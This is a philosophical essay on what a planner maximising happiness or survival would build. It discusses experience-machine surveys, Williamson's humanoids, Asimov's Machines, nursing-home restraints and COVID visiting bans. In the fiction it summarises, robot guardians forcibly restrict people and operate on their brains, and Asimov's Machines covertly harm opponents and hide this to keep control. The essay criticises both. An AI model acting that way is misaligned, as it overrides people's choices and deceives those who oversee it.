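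*Experience Machines, Conflicting Intuitions and the Bipartite Characterization of Well-being* (Stevenson, 2018) reports that hedonists have used such results to argue that there is no widespread intuition against their view. Weijers concluded more cautiously that his scenario gives no strong evidence for or against theories that count only mental states. His caution seems right, because the students read that experiences in the machine were "vastly more enjoyable", so a hedonist should say that the machine is clearly better for Boris, yet about 45 per cent of the students disagreed. The scenario also differs from Nozick's in several ways at once, so nobody can say how much of the change from 16 to 55 per cent is due to status quo bias.

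Weijers ran a similar scenario in 2011, in which people in the machine really made their own decisions, and 75 of 124 students (about 60 per cent) chose the machine for Boris. In the later wording, it only "felt like" they made decisions. The difference between the results is small and may be chance, but it is in the direction we would expect if some people care about making real choices.

### How much happiness is reality worth?

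Someone can choose the machine for Boris without being a hedonist. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, describes people who think reality is good in itself but a large amount of pleasure is worth more. Suppose, using invented numbers, that such a person scores the machine life at 90 for its happiness and adds 20 points to any life for being real. A prison life with a happiness of 10 scores 30 and an ordinary life at 55 scores 75, so she chooses the machine over both. A life in Monaco at 75 scores 95, so she chooses it over the machine. She gives reality the same value in all three choices.

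Rowland therefore rewrote the story of Boris so that both lives would be equally long and happy, and gave it to 81 people recruited online. Seventy-three, or 90 per cent, chose the real life. Seven of the eight who chose the machine gave explanations showing that they had ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

The Encyclopedia considers this study badly flawed because participants could not give the hedonist's answer, that the two lives were equally good. But Rowland had asked people to explain their choices, and only one of the 73 wrote that it made no difference. Most explained why reality matters in itself. Weijers and Nicholls (2018) raise a better objection to such comparisons, the "freebie problem". A person who is 99 per cent sure that reality has no value should still choose it if that means giving up nothing. People who chose the real life for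 Boris may therefore have only slightly doubted hedonism, without believing it false. Their written explanations suggest that most did believe it false, but do not show how much happiness anyone would give up for reality.

### Machines that break down, and a pill

Some people also reject Nozick's machine for reasons that the story rules out, such as the risk of a malfunction. In Weijers's survey, 34 per cent of those who refused the machine gave such reasons. In a 2018 study by Guido Löhr, 39 per cent of the lay people who chose reality and 46 per cent of the philosophers made errors in imagining the scenario. One philosopher wrote that he could not plug in because his girlfriend would be sad. Philosophers were also only slightly more consistent than lay people across different versions of the machine. Professional training therefore gives little reason to prefer the philosophers' verdict.

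These mistakes shrink the majority who side with Nozick but don't reverse it. If we discard a third of Weijers's 66 refusals, 44 remain, against 13 people who accepted the machine. Some of the supposed mistakes may also not be mistakes. Weijers counted people who called the machine unnatural as having overactive imaginations, but the Encyclopedia observes that its artificiality is one of Nozick's own reasons for refusing.

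Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven (2018) found a similar majority, with 71 per cent refusing the machine. When they offered the pleasure as a pill, the share accepting rose from 29 to 53 per cent. According to the Encyclopedia, the pill is a different thought experiment, because it changes people's mood but not their perception of the world. People who take it know where they are and who their friends are, but their feelings no longer fit what is happening to them.

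Drugging a town's water is much more like giving people the pill than putting them in the machine. If about half of people would accept the pill, we cannot assume that the large majorities who reject the machine would also reject the drugged water. Many people seem to object more strongly to a false life than to an artificial mood.

### Where does the preference for reality come from?

Silverstein's defence of hedonism does not depend on better surveys, because he accepts that most of us want contact with reality for its own sake and explains why. He argues that pleasure strengthens whatever desire led to it, until people want the thing itself. Someone who takes up philosophy for enjoyment, for example, may continue for a while after the enjoyment stops. Deception usually ends in suffering, so people learn to want the truth. People who pursue only their own happiness usually fail to get it,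 so that desire grows weaker. On this account, our horror at the machine is a useful habit that misleads us in this case, because false beliefs never cause suffering inside the machine.

The Encyclopedia objects that this explanation requires people to aim only at pleasure. It does not, because Silverstein says that conditioning gives us desires for things other than happiness. Bramble's objections are more serious. He asks how a person's desire for reality becomes a judgement that reality is good for other people. He shares the judgement but doubts that he has the desire. He also asks which judgements about well-being would survive this kind of explanation, since hedonists need some too. The judgement that pleasure is good presumably also has a history.

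Silverstein goes further and claims that hedonism best explains why all our desires lead back to happiness. But conditioning explains this without hedonism. If pleasure strengthens the desires that lead to it, our desires will tend to lead towards pleasure regardless of what is good for us.

Sharon Hewitt (2009), as summarised in the Encyclopedia, argues more generally that we cannot infer final value directly from our reaction to the machine. We form that reaction before reflecting on it, and reflection may not reveal where it came from. This is a good reason for modesty about what the machine shows, and equally about the value of pleasure.

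Silverstein also thinks that we may be mistaking an ugly or unworthy life for one that goes badly for the person living it. That may be so, but a planner who treats happiness as the good cannot use this defence, because if the life lacks some other kind of value, a planner looking for the best world has to count that loss.

### Could the machine supply love?

Bramble (2016), in *A New Defense of Hedonism about Well-Being*, is a hedonist, but he finds that plugging into the experience machine does not seem best even when he sets his fears and biases aside. He argues that hedonism may support this judgment, because the machine might be unable to give the full pleasures of love. He thinks that over many years only someone who really loves you will respond in the right ways, and that you will feel the difference even if you never work out what is wrong. His example is the hero of *The Truman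 Show*, who grows up among skilled actors without knowing it, is miserable, and is drawn at once to the one woman who cares about him. Bramble also thinks that many of us would happily enter a shared machine with our friends.

This defence conflicts with Nozick's story, which includes the pleasures of loving and being loved. Bramble accepts that plugging in would be best if a machine could work out the right behaviour, but adds that we should give little weight to our intuitions about such a machine because we cannot picture how it would work. A planner would therefore treat the missing pleasures as a technical problem and build the tanks once it had solved it.

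Bramble also holds that a pleasure adds to a life only if it brings something new in kind or degree, and that exact repetitions add nothing in themselves. Years at Smart's electrodes would then be worth little more than the first few evenings, which would change what the planner builds. But his definition treats pain in the same way. A thousandth migraine exactly like the first would do no further harm in itself, and a planner would have no reason to cure it for its own sake. That seems worse than the result he wanted to avoid.

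### Accepting the machine

According to Bramble, most hedonists accept that plugging in would be best and blame our reluctance on fear, confusion or bias. This position is consistent, but its appeal depends on what Bramble calls the experience requirement, the principle that nothing can benefit or harm people unless it affects how their lives feel to them.

Bramble argues for the principle by considering the dead. Vincent van Gogh became very famous after his death, but this did not make his life a fortunate one, since he was lonely and few people valued his work. Bramble asks why it should matter whether people are still alive if fame could benefit them without affecting their experience.

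Nozick's view suggests an answer. The contact with reality that he values consists of exploring the world, responding to it and changing it, which only a living person can do. So we can agree that fame came too late for van Gogh and still think that a man whose children secretly detest him is missing something. Hedonists have to deny that he is. They may do so, but they need an argument for the experience requirement that does not already assume that a deception he never notices cannot make his life worse.

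### Better pleasures and true pleasures

Mill's preference for the pleasures of the intellect counts against soma and electrodes, but not obviously against the experience machine, which can provide the experience of writing a great poem. Nozick complained that nobody had properly formulated the distinction between higher and lower pleasures, or said whether enough of a lower pleasure could outweigh a higher one. Without an answer, a planner cannot tell how much of a lower pleasure, if any, would make up for the loss of a higher one.

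Whether Mill remains a hedonist depends on what makes a pleasure higher. If it is the feeling, he remains one, and a planner could satisfy him with a drug that produced the feeling of understanding Plato. If it is the thinking itself, the drug would not satisfy him, but then something besides the feeling makes the life better. Wendy Donner, a Mill scholar, responds similarly to the experience machine, arguing that authentic pleasures are superior in quality to hallucinated ones. Silverstein replies that a theory that distinguishes two identical feelings by their causes is no longer about experience alone.

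Feldman's truth-adjusted hedonism is meant to answer the experience machine objection. If a pleasure taken in something false counts for a tenth of one taken in something true, a machine life with 100 units of pleasure is worth 10, and a real life with 30 units is worth 30. The planner prefers the real life until it can build a machine that gives more than 300 units. Feldman could stop the planner from ever preferring the machine by giving false pleasures no value, but then a child's delight in Father Christmas would do the child no good.

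Adjusting the value of pleasures for truth also doesn't rule out drugs, because a planner could leave everyone's beliefs alone and give them a pill that made them ecstatic about plain facts, such as that grass is green. Feldman's other adjustment, for desert, would rule out ecstasy over grass. But the planner would then need to know which things deserve pleasure, and a list of those things would look much like an objective-list theory of the good.

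On Feldman's view, nothing is good for a person except pleasure, so the name "hedonism" is not absurd. But two people whose lives feel exactly the same can still differ in well-being if one is deceived. Feldman has therefore given up the claim Nozick attacked, that only experience makes a life better or worse.

### From one life to everyone's

Nozick asked each reader about a single life, but a planner decides for everybody. If everyone is plugged in, some reasons for refusing no longer apply, because nobody is left outside who needs help and, if people share one illusion, nobody is alone in it. Nozick thought a shared tank might be less objectionable, though still objectionable.

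K. Inglis (2021) asked people at a Chinese university to imagine every sentient being attached to a machine that gives constant, heroin-like pleasure but no simulated world. Only 5.3 per cent called this a good future that we should want to achieve. The Encyclopedia warns that participants may have imagined boredom or squalor, and that asking about everyone may prompt moral judgements instead of judgements about well-being.

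That warning matters less for a planner, who is making a moral choice. Weijers asked what was best for Boris himself, while Inglis asked whether a whole future was good. The two studies also used different machines and different groups, so comparing their results does not isolate the effect of changing the question. But a person could consistently choose the machine for Boris and reject it for the world, if a good world needs more than lives that go well for the people living them. A happiness planner cannot make that distinction, because it judges a world only by adding up the happiness of the lives in it.

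It also gives no weight to people's refusals. Suppose the machine would give each resident of the invented town a happiness of 9.5, and 16 per cent agree to enter, as in Weijers's survey. With 160 people in the machine and 840 outside at 6.5, the town's total happiness is 6,980. Putting the 840 who refused into the machine as well would raise the total to 9,500.

Bramble insists that hedonism does not make it permissible to force pleasure on people, and cites Mill's point that force rarely produces much pleasure. But for a planner whose only rule is to maximise happiness, Mill's point is a prediction, and here it is false. The planner could connect the other 840 in their sleep and, as Bramble notes in another context, would not have to erase their memories of plugging in, because they would have none.

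## What world would a planner build by protecting life above all?

A planner whose first concern was survival would have no reason to put anyone in an experience machine unless that was the safest place for them. Its other choices would depend on what it counted as protecting life, because the phrase can mean several things and some of them conflict.

### Deaths, lives and years

Everyone who is born dies, so the total number of deaths will equal the total number of births. A planner that wants as few deaths as possible therefore has to prevent births, because postponing the deaths of people who are already alive doesn't reduce the total. A planner that wants as many lives as possible has to increase births instead.

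The invented town has room for exactly 1,000 people, and a newborn replaces each resident who dies unless the planner stops births. The table covers one century.

| Policy | Births | Deaths | Years of life lived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary lives of 80 years | 1,250 | 1,250 | 100,000 |
| Guarded lives of 95 years | 1,053 | 1,053 | 100,000 |
| Short lives of 40 years | 2,500 | 2,500 | 100,000 |
| Lives of 80 years, no births | 0 | 1,000 | 40,000 |

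The last row assumes that the residents' ages are evenly spread, so that on average they have 40 years left.

The planner that minimises deaths chooses the town without births, which dies out. After a century, that town has had only slightly fewer deaths than the guarded town, but after a thousand years it has still had only 1,000, while the guarded town has had more than 10,000. The planner that maximises the number of lives chooses the shortest lives, because in a full town nobody can be born until somebody dies.

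The last column is more surprising. In a town that always holds 1,000 people, the residents live a combined 1,000 years every year, no matter how long each person lives. A planner that wants the most total years of life would therefore enlarge the town, and would care about safety only if deaths exceeded births. To have a reason to protect people otherwise, the planner must care how long each person lives, or how long the people now alive will keep living. This is what most of us mean by protecting life, and this aim leads to the enclosure.

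### Absolute priority

A planner can want people to live long without locking them up, because it can also want them to enjoy themselves and accept some danger for the sake of that. Locking them up follows from giving life absolute priority, which means that any gain in life, however small, outweighs every gain in anything else.

In a hypothetical country of ten million people, people enjoy 3,000 different activities, each of which kills one person a year. Half a million of them swim, and the one who drowns loses 40 years of life, so a year of swimming shortens each swimmer's life by about 42 minutes on average. A planner that gives life absolute priority bans swimming to prevent that one death, without weighing the pleasure of the half a million swimmers against it. It bans cycling, dancing and the rest of the 3,000 activities for the same reason, which leaves people with nothing to enjoy.

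The planner would approve all 3,000 bans even if it considered them together rather than one at a time, because they would save 3,000 lives a year and it counts nothing against them. Together, the activities give the average person a yearly risk of death of 3 in 10,000. Over 80 years, that is about a 2.4 per cent chance of losing 40 years, so the bans add roughly one year to the average life. In exchange, the planner takes away everything people enjoy. A planner that weighed life against enjoyment, by putting a finite price on risk as governments do, might have banned only the least popular activities, because each remaining pleasure matters more as the others disappear.

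If protecting life has absolute priority, happiness can still break ties, but exact ties are rare. Suppose a walk in the park carries an extra risk of death of one in a billion compared with staying at home. If ten million people each take a hundred walks a year, that adds one death a year on average, so the planner closes the parks. It might reopen them if sitting at home turned out to be worse for the heart, but it would then choose people's routes to protect their health, even if they enjoyed other routes more.

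The planner could ignore risks below some threshold, such as one in a million per person per year, but its decisions would then depend on how it groups activities. Judged separately, swimming would be allowed, since its risk spread over the whole country is only one in ten million, and so would the other 2,999 activities. If the planner treated eleven water sports as one activity, their combined risk would exceed the threshold and it would ban them all. A planner that used the threshold to allow all 3,000 activities would also give up the absolute priority of protecting life, because it would let 3,000 people die each year for the sake of enjoyment.

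### The humanoids

Jack Williamson's story *With Folded Hands* (Astounding Science Fiction, 1947) is about guardians of this kind. Small black robots called humanoids open an agency in the town of Two Rivers and offer their services for free. A single brain on a distant planet controls them all under a Prime Directive "to serve and obey, and guard men from harm". Underhill, who sells older, clumsier robots, soon has no customers.

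The humanoids first take over people's jobs. They replace the clerk at the drugstore, the bank's cashiers and many of the police. One of them stops Underhill after he drives through a red light, and explains that driving is too dangerous for human beings and that every car will soon have a humanoid driver. Then they rebuild his house with doors that only they can open. They take away his son's darts. When Underhill bitterly suggests wooden blocks instead, a humanoid says that wood is hard and can splinter, and offers soft plastic ones. It plans to remove the tools from his workshop next. Later he finds that the humanoids have made the bathroom taps impossible for him to work, in case he tries to drown himself.

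His wife, Aurora, is delighted at first, because the humanoids do the housework and style her hair. Then they stop her from cooking, because of the hot stove and sharp knives, and take her sewing needles. They remove her novels, which are about unhappy people in dangerous situations. Finally they take her sweets, because being even slightly overweight reduces life expectancy.

Almost none of these bans depends on a false belief, since stoves do burn people and knives do cut them. The humanoids can justify each ban individually by the same reasoning as the ban on swimming, and they cannot weigh Aurora's complaint that it is all too much against a burn.

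Underhill's lodger, Sledge, turns out to be the humanoids' inventor. His earlier discovery had made possible the weapons used in a war that laid waste to his planet. He built the humanoids after that war and made their Prime Directive impossible for anyone to change, so that no politician could turn them into weapons. He learned what was wrong when a stranger tried to kill him. The humanoids then told him that many people had needed brain surgery, drugs and hypnosis to make them happy under the directive. They operated on the stranger too, and he woke with a silly grin, saying how much he liked them. Sledge went to see how people were living and found them idle. The humanoids had forbidden most active sports, and also science, because laboratories can produce danger. They supervised sex, and they kept anything lethal out of reach so that nobody could commit suicide.

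Sledge tries to destroy the controlling brain and fails. The humanoids operate on him, and he wakes cheerful, with no memory of inventing them. They tell Underhill that they removed a tumour that caused delusions. In the last scene Underhill assures the humanoid driving him home that he is perfectly happy and won't need an operation.

A guardian that ranks happiness below safety thus ends up using the World State's methods. Giving people back the activities they miss would lead to deaths, so the guardian changes the people until they no longer miss them. In Williamson's 1949 novel *The Humanoids*, it does this with a drug called Euphoride, the same name Yudkowsky gave to the imaginary drug in his argument with Hibbard. A planner that cared only about life would do this only if misery shortened lives, as it does when it leads to suicide.

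Some of the story's repellent details do not follow from protecting life. The humanoids lie about Sledge's tumour, and they take away Aurora's novels, which seem unlikely to have killed her. Nobody forbids Underhill's daughter, Gay, to play the violin, but she gives it up because her new teachers play so well that she sees no point in practising. Any helpers that talented might have the same effect, whether or not they cared about safety. Williamson later traced the story's mood to his early childhood on a remote ranch in Mexico, where his frightened mother kept him in a crib for too long, and readers may share his resentment of being treated as a baby. But an honest guardian that allowed novels and did not outplay Gay would still take away the stove, the car and the skates.

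### Robots that may not stand by

Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, to let one come to harm. If the law only banned injury, a robot could obey it by standing still while people smoked and climbed mountains. But under the clause on inaction, a robot also breaks the law whenever it allows a harm it could have prevented, so a sufficiently powerful robot would have to stop people from smoking and climbing mountains.

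The two parts can also conflict, since preventing one person's injury may require injuring someone else. A humanoid tells Underhill that its kind can injure a person only "to prevent greater injury to another". The ban on injury is therefore not absolute, and the humanoids must weigh the injury they would cause against the injury they would prevent.

In Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), computers called the Machines manage the economies of the world's four regions. Stephen Byerley, the World Co-ordinator, discovers that they have been making small errors that hurt people and companies connected with a movement against them. Susan Calvin, an expert on robots, concludes that the errors are deliberate. The Machines have extended the First Law from each human being to humanity as a whole. They have decided that humanity would come to harm without them, so they do a little harm to a few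 opponents to stay in charge.

People under the Machines keep their stoves and skates but lose control over their common future, and the Machines conceal the loss to avoid provoking resistance. Calvin tells Byerley that humanity never had such control, because it was always at the mercy of economic and natural forces. She has a point about history, but people could study those forces and try to resist them, whereas the Machines hide what they are doing. Protecting humanity, rather than each person, can allow far more freedom in daily life, but it also allows the planner to sacrifice individuals.

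### The dignity of risk

No real institution has had the humanoids' powers, but some have put safety first for people who could not easily refuse. *The Dignity of Risk and the Mentally Retarded* (Perske, 1972) argued that American services for people with intellectual disabilities had protected them so thoroughly that they could hardly grow up. Robert Perske ran an association for disabled children in Omaha, Nebraska, and had toured Sweden and Denmark to study their services.

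Perske wrote that there can be "a dehumanizing indignity in safety". He described clubs in Stockholm, with about 20 members each, where disabled young people met college students. To become full members, they had to learn to find their own way to a clubroom in the city centre. Leaders sometimes planned a day out and then arranged to be "called away", so the members had to entertain themselves. In a Swedish workshop, Perske saw a 19-year-old man with Down's syndrome operating a punch press that could have crushed his hand. The risks were normal for the industry, and Perske asked only that disabled people be allowed normal risks.

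Perske's essay describes well what protection had taken away, but it is weak on the harm that risk causes, because it gives no injury figures and compares no groups. One of his stories also shows how protecting people can get in the way of saving a life. When a ten-year-old boy from an institution was lost in freezing woods, two disabled teenagers who lived there asked to join the search. They had to wait for a staff member to get permission before they could go out and find him. The institution had 75 other teenagers who might have helped if it had not been so careful with them. Perske's argument has lasted, and *40 Big Ideas*, from the University of Minnesota, describes the right to be in situations that involve risk as a foundation of the self-determination movement.

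### Belts and bed rails

Nursing homes provide better evidence about injuries. Many restrain residents with belts, bed rails or chairs with fixed tables. *Short-term effects of an educational intervention on physical restraint use* cites estimates that 49 to 61 per cent of residents are restrained in Dutch homes for older people with dementia and similar conditions. In one study of Dutch homes, 80 per cent of the restrained residents were restrained to prevent falls and the injuries they cause.

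Restraints do not seem to prevent falls or injuries. In 1996 Capezuti and colleagues found that, among the kind of residents homes tend to restrain, those who were restrained had no lower risk of either. *The Effectiveness of Educational Training or Multicomponent Programs*, a review of experimental studies, says that current evidence does not support using restraint to prevent falls, and questions its safety.

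In a four-year study of hospital patients, *Prevalence, Risk Factors and Outcomes Associated with Physical Restraint*, 22.5 per cent of restrained patients fell, against 2.7 per cent of the others. This doesn't show that restraint causes most falls among restrained patients, because only 46 of the 174 who fell did so after staff had applied the restraint. For most of the rest, the fall may have been why staff restrained them.

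A trial can separate the effects of restraint from the effects of frailty in the people restrained. *Evaluation of an evidence-based guidance on the reduction of physical restraints* (Haut, Köpke and colleagues, 2009) describes a German trial that randomly assigned whole nursing homes either to a programme that taught staff to use fewer restraints or to standard information. According to *Implementation of a multicomponent intervention to prevent physical restraints*, the plan for a larger trial in 120 homes with about 10,800 residents, the programme was effective and safe. In American long-term care, the share of residents restrained fell from between 28 and 37 per cent to about 5 per cent in 2007, after stricter regulation, according to *The Effect of a Restraint Reduction Program on Physical Restraint Rates*.

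Belts are therefore a poor means of protecting life. A planner that wanted residents to live long would untie them and perhaps give them the soft floors of Underhill's house. Better technology can make protection less oppressive. For example, a humanoid beside every stove could catch Aurora's hand before she burned it. But letting her cook under supervision would still be very slightly more dangerous than cooking for her, and if protecting life has absolute priority, that difference is enough to justify banning her from cooking.

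### Closed doors in the pandemic

COVID-19 reached nursing homes in early 2020, and *Psychosocial Impact of COVID-19 Nursing Home Restrictions on Visitors of Residents* reports that over 40 per cent of confirmed deaths from the disease up to that time had been in residential care. In March and April many governments banned all visitors. *From wave to wave*, a Dutch national study, reports that family and friends could not enter, residents could not go out, and the homes often turned away physiotherapists, psychologists and hairdressers.

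Gerritsen, Backhaus and colleagues (2021) surveyed 76 Dutch nursing homes in May 2020, September 2020 and March 2021 for *The Impact of Visitation Guidelines During COVID-19 on Well-Being and Daily Life*. They found that the ban on visitors had harmed residents' well-being and that homes could receive visitors safely. They concluded that a general ban was unnecessary and might do more harm than good. That conclusion is reasonable for later bans, when homes had learned how to arrange visits. It is less certain for March 2020, when nobody knew much about how the virus spread, and we cannot estimate from such a survey how many deaths the first ban prevented.

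The evidence on residents' moods is also mixed. In *Caring for Older People during and beyond the COVID-19 Pandemic*, care workers described residents who were often in tears, believed their families had abandoned them, and declined physically and in memory. But *The impact of protective measures against COVID-19 on the wellbeing of residents*, a review that found 20 quantitative and 8 qualitative studies of residents, includes two that followed residents over time and reported little change in depression or anxiety. In one, both stayed mostly stable for two months after the first lockdown. In the other, monthly records from before and during the lockdown showed no effect on either. Residents may have missed their families badly without becoming depressed, which a depression scale would not measure.

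Some of the harm again came from imperfect means of protecting residents. Visitors help with personal care, and *COVID-19 related visiting ban in nursing homes as a source of concern* (Pirhonen, Forma and Pietilä, 2022) points out that visits also let relatives see how well a home is looking after someone. A ban that removes this help and this check may itself harm some residents' health, though a perfect guardian would not need visitors for either.

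The ban would have caused other losses however well it worked. *End of life care in UK care homes during the COVID-19 pandemic* describes families who could see a dying relative only by video call or through a window, and some residents were too ill to leave their beds for such visits. Relatives of people with dementia feared that they would have become strangers by the time visits resumed. Even if the ban had saved everyone it was meant to save, a woman who died of heart failure that April would still have died without her husband beside her. Keeping him out may have been right if letting him in would have endangered other residents, but it would still have been a loss to them both. A planner that gives life absolute priority cannot count this loss, and it would ban visitors in every later year too, since they also bring influenza.

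### What Hobbes meant by safety

The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes shares the humanoids' concern for safety, but he includes more in it than survival. Arandia, in *Thomas Hobbes*, quotes him calling death "the chiefest of natural evils", which everyone shuns as naturally as a stone falls. In *Part II* of *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes writes that a ruler holds power in order to secure the safety of the people. By safety he means not only "a bare Preservation" but also all the other contentments of life that people can acquire by lawful work without danger to the state.

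Hobbes also says the ruler should pursue safety through public instruction and general laws rather than by managing each person's life, apart from protecting individuals from injuries when they complain. He says that an unnecessary law is not a good one, and he compares laws to hedges, which keep travellers on the road without stopping them, whereas the humanoids' laws would eventually stop everyone from acting freely.

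Hobbes's view is still not a very reliable basis for objecting to the humanoids. The laws he compares to hedges are partly meant to keep people from hurting themselves through rashness, and the humanoids would give the same reason for the missing door knobs. He leaves the ruler to judge which laws are necessary, and the contentments he allows must not endanger the commonwealth. But he also explains what safety is for. Earlier in *Leviathan*, he writes that people give up their freedom to a ruler for the security of their lives and for the means of preserving life so as not to grow weary of it. A ruler who protects people in a way that makes them weary of life therefore fails to provide part of what they gave up their freedom for.

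### Sacred lives

Holding life sacred does not necessarily commit people to the enclosure. The religious traditions that speak this way mainly ask people not to kill, which resembles Asimov's ban on injury without the clause on inaction. People can obey that rule completely and still take risks such as swimming, because it does not require them to make their own lives, or anyone else's, as long as possible. Many of the same traditions honour martyrs, and Catholic teaching allows patients to refuse treatment whose burdens are out of proportion to its benefits. Jewish law comes closer to giving life priority, since saving a life overrides almost every other commandment, including rest on the Sabbath, but it still requires people to accept death rather than commit murder.

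A planner that maximises survival may even have to kill in ways these traditions forbid. If the organs of one healthy person could save five patients, a planner that counted only the six people's lives or years of life would kill the healthy person. The prohibition on killing rules this out, even though more people die as a result.

The unacceptable-world objection does not apply to the sanctity of life understood as a prohibition, because a prohibition has no highest-scoring world. But a prohibition only constrains what a planner may do, so the planner would still need a definition of the good to decide what to build.

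### What does the enclosure refute?

In a freer town, people might live for 94 years instead of the guarded town's 95, but be allowed to swim, cook and receive visitors. Most people would accept that the freer town is better, including many who think that life is sacred or that death is the worst thing that can happen to them. Their judgment is strong evidence that life isn't the only good and shouldn't have absolute priority over other goods. It doesn't count against the view that life is valuable in itself, or that it is more important than any other single good.

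We have to be alive to enjoy anything else, which is why death is usually such a great loss. Someone might use this to defend giving life absolute priority, but it is a reason to value life for the things it contains, so it can't justify giving up those things to have more life. We also need to breathe to enjoy anything, and nobody concludes that clean air outweighs everything that breathing makes possible.

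A defender may instead hold that being alive is good whatever a life contains. The guarded town is then not the best the planner can do. If it could keep unconscious bodies alive for 200 years in sealed vaults, that would be better than 95 years of walks and plastic blocks. Very few people want this for themselves. If the defender replies that only conscious life counts, the planner will keep people conscious in the vaults, and the defender has to say what else they should experience.

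Hedonists can easily explain what is missing from the enclosure, since its residents are bored and miserable. That explanation no longer applies after the operation, which leaves the humanoids' patients safe and very happy. If surgery can keep them that way, hedonists have no complaint left about how their lives are going.

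## Are risk and novelty good in themselves?

After the humanoids' surgery, their patients are safe and cheerful, but nothing dangerous or new will ever happen to them. Someone who thinks these patients are still missing something may believe that risk and novelty are good in themselves. But risk and novelty may only be means to learning, achievement and relief from boredom, in which case a planner could look for safer ways to provide those.

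### Danger and difficulty

Danger seems to have no value by itself. Russian roulette is more dangerous than climbing most mountains, but nobody thinks the danger makes it any better. Danger might still add value to a worthwhile activity such as climbing, and the usual suggestion is that it makes the activity an achievement.

Gwen Bradford (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, defines an achievement as a difficult process, competently carried out, that ends in some product. The product need not be valuable. Climbing Everest is an achievement even though standing on top is worth nothing in itself, while arriving there by helicopter is hardly one, because the process isn't difficult. Difficulty varies from person to person, so tying shoelaces is an achievement for a man with one arm but not for most other people. Winning the lottery doesn't count because it takes no competence, but an achievement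 can involve luck, as the discovery of penicillin did.

Danger isn't part of this definition, and Bradford's examples include baking a soufflé and growing a bonsai tree. The definition also doesn't require that failure be likely. Washing a week's clothes by hand takes a lot of effort, but almost anyone who keeps going will finish. The result must, however, depend on the person's own effort. If a planner secretly arranged for everyone to win at chess, nobody's victory would be an achievement. Residents must therefore be able to fail, if only by giving up, but failing need not hurt them, so a planner could supply this kind of achievement safely.

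Bradford thinks difficulty is valuable because it exercises the will, which she regards as a characteristic human capacity, like reason. An obvious objection is that this would give us a reason to start washing clothes by hand, and nobody has one. She replies that people do bake bread and brew beer when they could easily buy better, and that we usually have more valuable achievements to pursue than laundry. That is a fair answer for someone deciding how to spend their spare time, but a planner who maximised difficulty would take away labour-saving tools. Bradford avoids this result by denying that difficulty is the most important good, but the planner would still need to know how much difficulty to give up for comfort.

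Opportunities for courage are harder to provide safely. Suppose a planner hangs an invisible net under a cliff. The climb is as hard as before, but climbers who know about the net no longer need to be brave about falling. Climbers who don't know are still brave, but they are deceived about the danger, and deception is one of the things people dislike about the experience machine. So a planner who values courage has to leave people something real to lose, though it could be a championship or their dignity in front of an audience rather than their lives.

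Most of us admire a firefighter more than a nervous public speaker, but we would not leave a house burning so that the firefighter could be brave. This suggests that the chance to show courage is a poor reason to create dangers, even though courage is a good response to those that already exist.

### Games in a world without needs

In *The Grasshopper* (1978), the philosopher Bernard Suits defines playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles." A golfer could drop the ball into the hole by hand, but accepts a rule against it because without the rule there would be no golf. Suits adds that putting such obstacles in one's own way outside a game would be "a decidedly irrational thing to do" (quoted in The Marginalian, 2026).

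Suits then imagines a Utopia in which machines instantly supply everything people need, and have cured their unhappiness and solved every scientific problem. He argues that the only thing left to do would be to play games. A man who builds a house when he could have one at once is playing a game, and so is a man who tries to make a discovery when he could look up the answer. *Utopia and the meaning of life* (2019) draws the lesson that people should seek challenges for the sake of overcoming them.

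Suits's Utopia is a strong reply to the complaint that a perfectly safe world would leave people nothing to strive for, because its residents can still work hard and fail. Philosophical Disquisitions (2018) sets out an objection from the philosopher Christopher Yorke, who argues that we cannot make sense of this ideal because we have no clear idea of what utopian games would involve. That seems too strong, since nobody in 1800 could have described a video game, yet people now enjoy them. Yorke does give a reason to hesitate before building such a world, because we would be choosing it without knowing what people would do all day.

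Suits himself raises a more serious worry through his Grasshopper, who fears that most people would not think life worth living unless they believed they were doing something useful. In Williamson's story, nobody needs Gay to play the violin, though she could keep practising, and playing it well would still be an achievement on Bradford's theory.

We can also doubt how much being needed is worth. Bradford allows that an achievement is more valuable when its product is more valuable, so a researcher who cures cancer has achieved something better than one who solves a puzzle. Once a planner has cured cancer, nobody can achieve that again, but it would be monstrous to keep the disease so that future researchers could cure it. If being needed has final value, relieving a serious need easily outweighs it.

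### Experiments in living

In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill made the classic case for trying new ways of life. He argued that as long as people are imperfect, there should be different "experiments of living", because nobody can tell how good a way of life is until someone has tried it. He added that people differ and, like plants, cannot all thrive in the same conditions. In both arguments, novelty is a means of finding out how to live, so a planner who already knew what would suit each resident would not need the experiments.

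Mill also thought that people develop judgement and self-control only by making choices, and that someone who lets others choose his plan of life needs no faculty except ape-like imitation. On this view, a planner cannot develop these abilities in people by choosing for them, however well it chooses. But people don't need novelty to develop them either, since a person may consider the alternatives and choose to live as her grandmother did.

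### Three hundred years at forty-two

In his essay "The Makropulos Case" (1973), the philosopher Bernard Williams gave a different reason to think that people need novelty and that it must run out. The essay discusses Elina Makropulos, the heroine of a play by Karel Čapek and an opera by Leoš Janáček. An elixir has kept her at the age of 42 for three hundred years. She has become cold and indifferent to everything. She refuses to take the elixir again and dies.

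Williams argues that this was not just her bad luck. If her character stays the same, everything meaningful that could happen to someone like her will eventually have happened. If her character changes enough to keep her interested, it is unclear why she should now look forward to a life built around interests she does not yet have.

John Martin Fischer, an American philosopher, replied in "Why Immortality Is Not So Bad" (1994) that some pleasures are repeatable. A man who climbs a mountain to prove that he can may never want to do it again, but he can keep enjoying good meals, music and sex if he leaves time between them. The other half of Williams's argument is also doubtful. A child can look forward to growing up, even though he will care about quite different things as an adult.

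These replies make it less certain that a very long life must become tedious. They also support the planner's case for the safe enclosure, though most critics of Williams did not have that in mind. If music and dinner can please a person for centuries, residents who live to 95 may need little novelty.

### A mind that never gets bored

Fischer's pleasures keep their appeal because people's appetites return after a rest. In *In Praise of Boredom* (2009), Yudkowsky considers a mind that would not need the rest, and argues that intelligence alone does not make a mind keep seeking new things. Any mind with a goal has some reason to explore, because it may find a better way to reach the goal. But that reason weakens as the mind has less left to discover and less time to use what it finds, and the mind then repeats the best method it has found.

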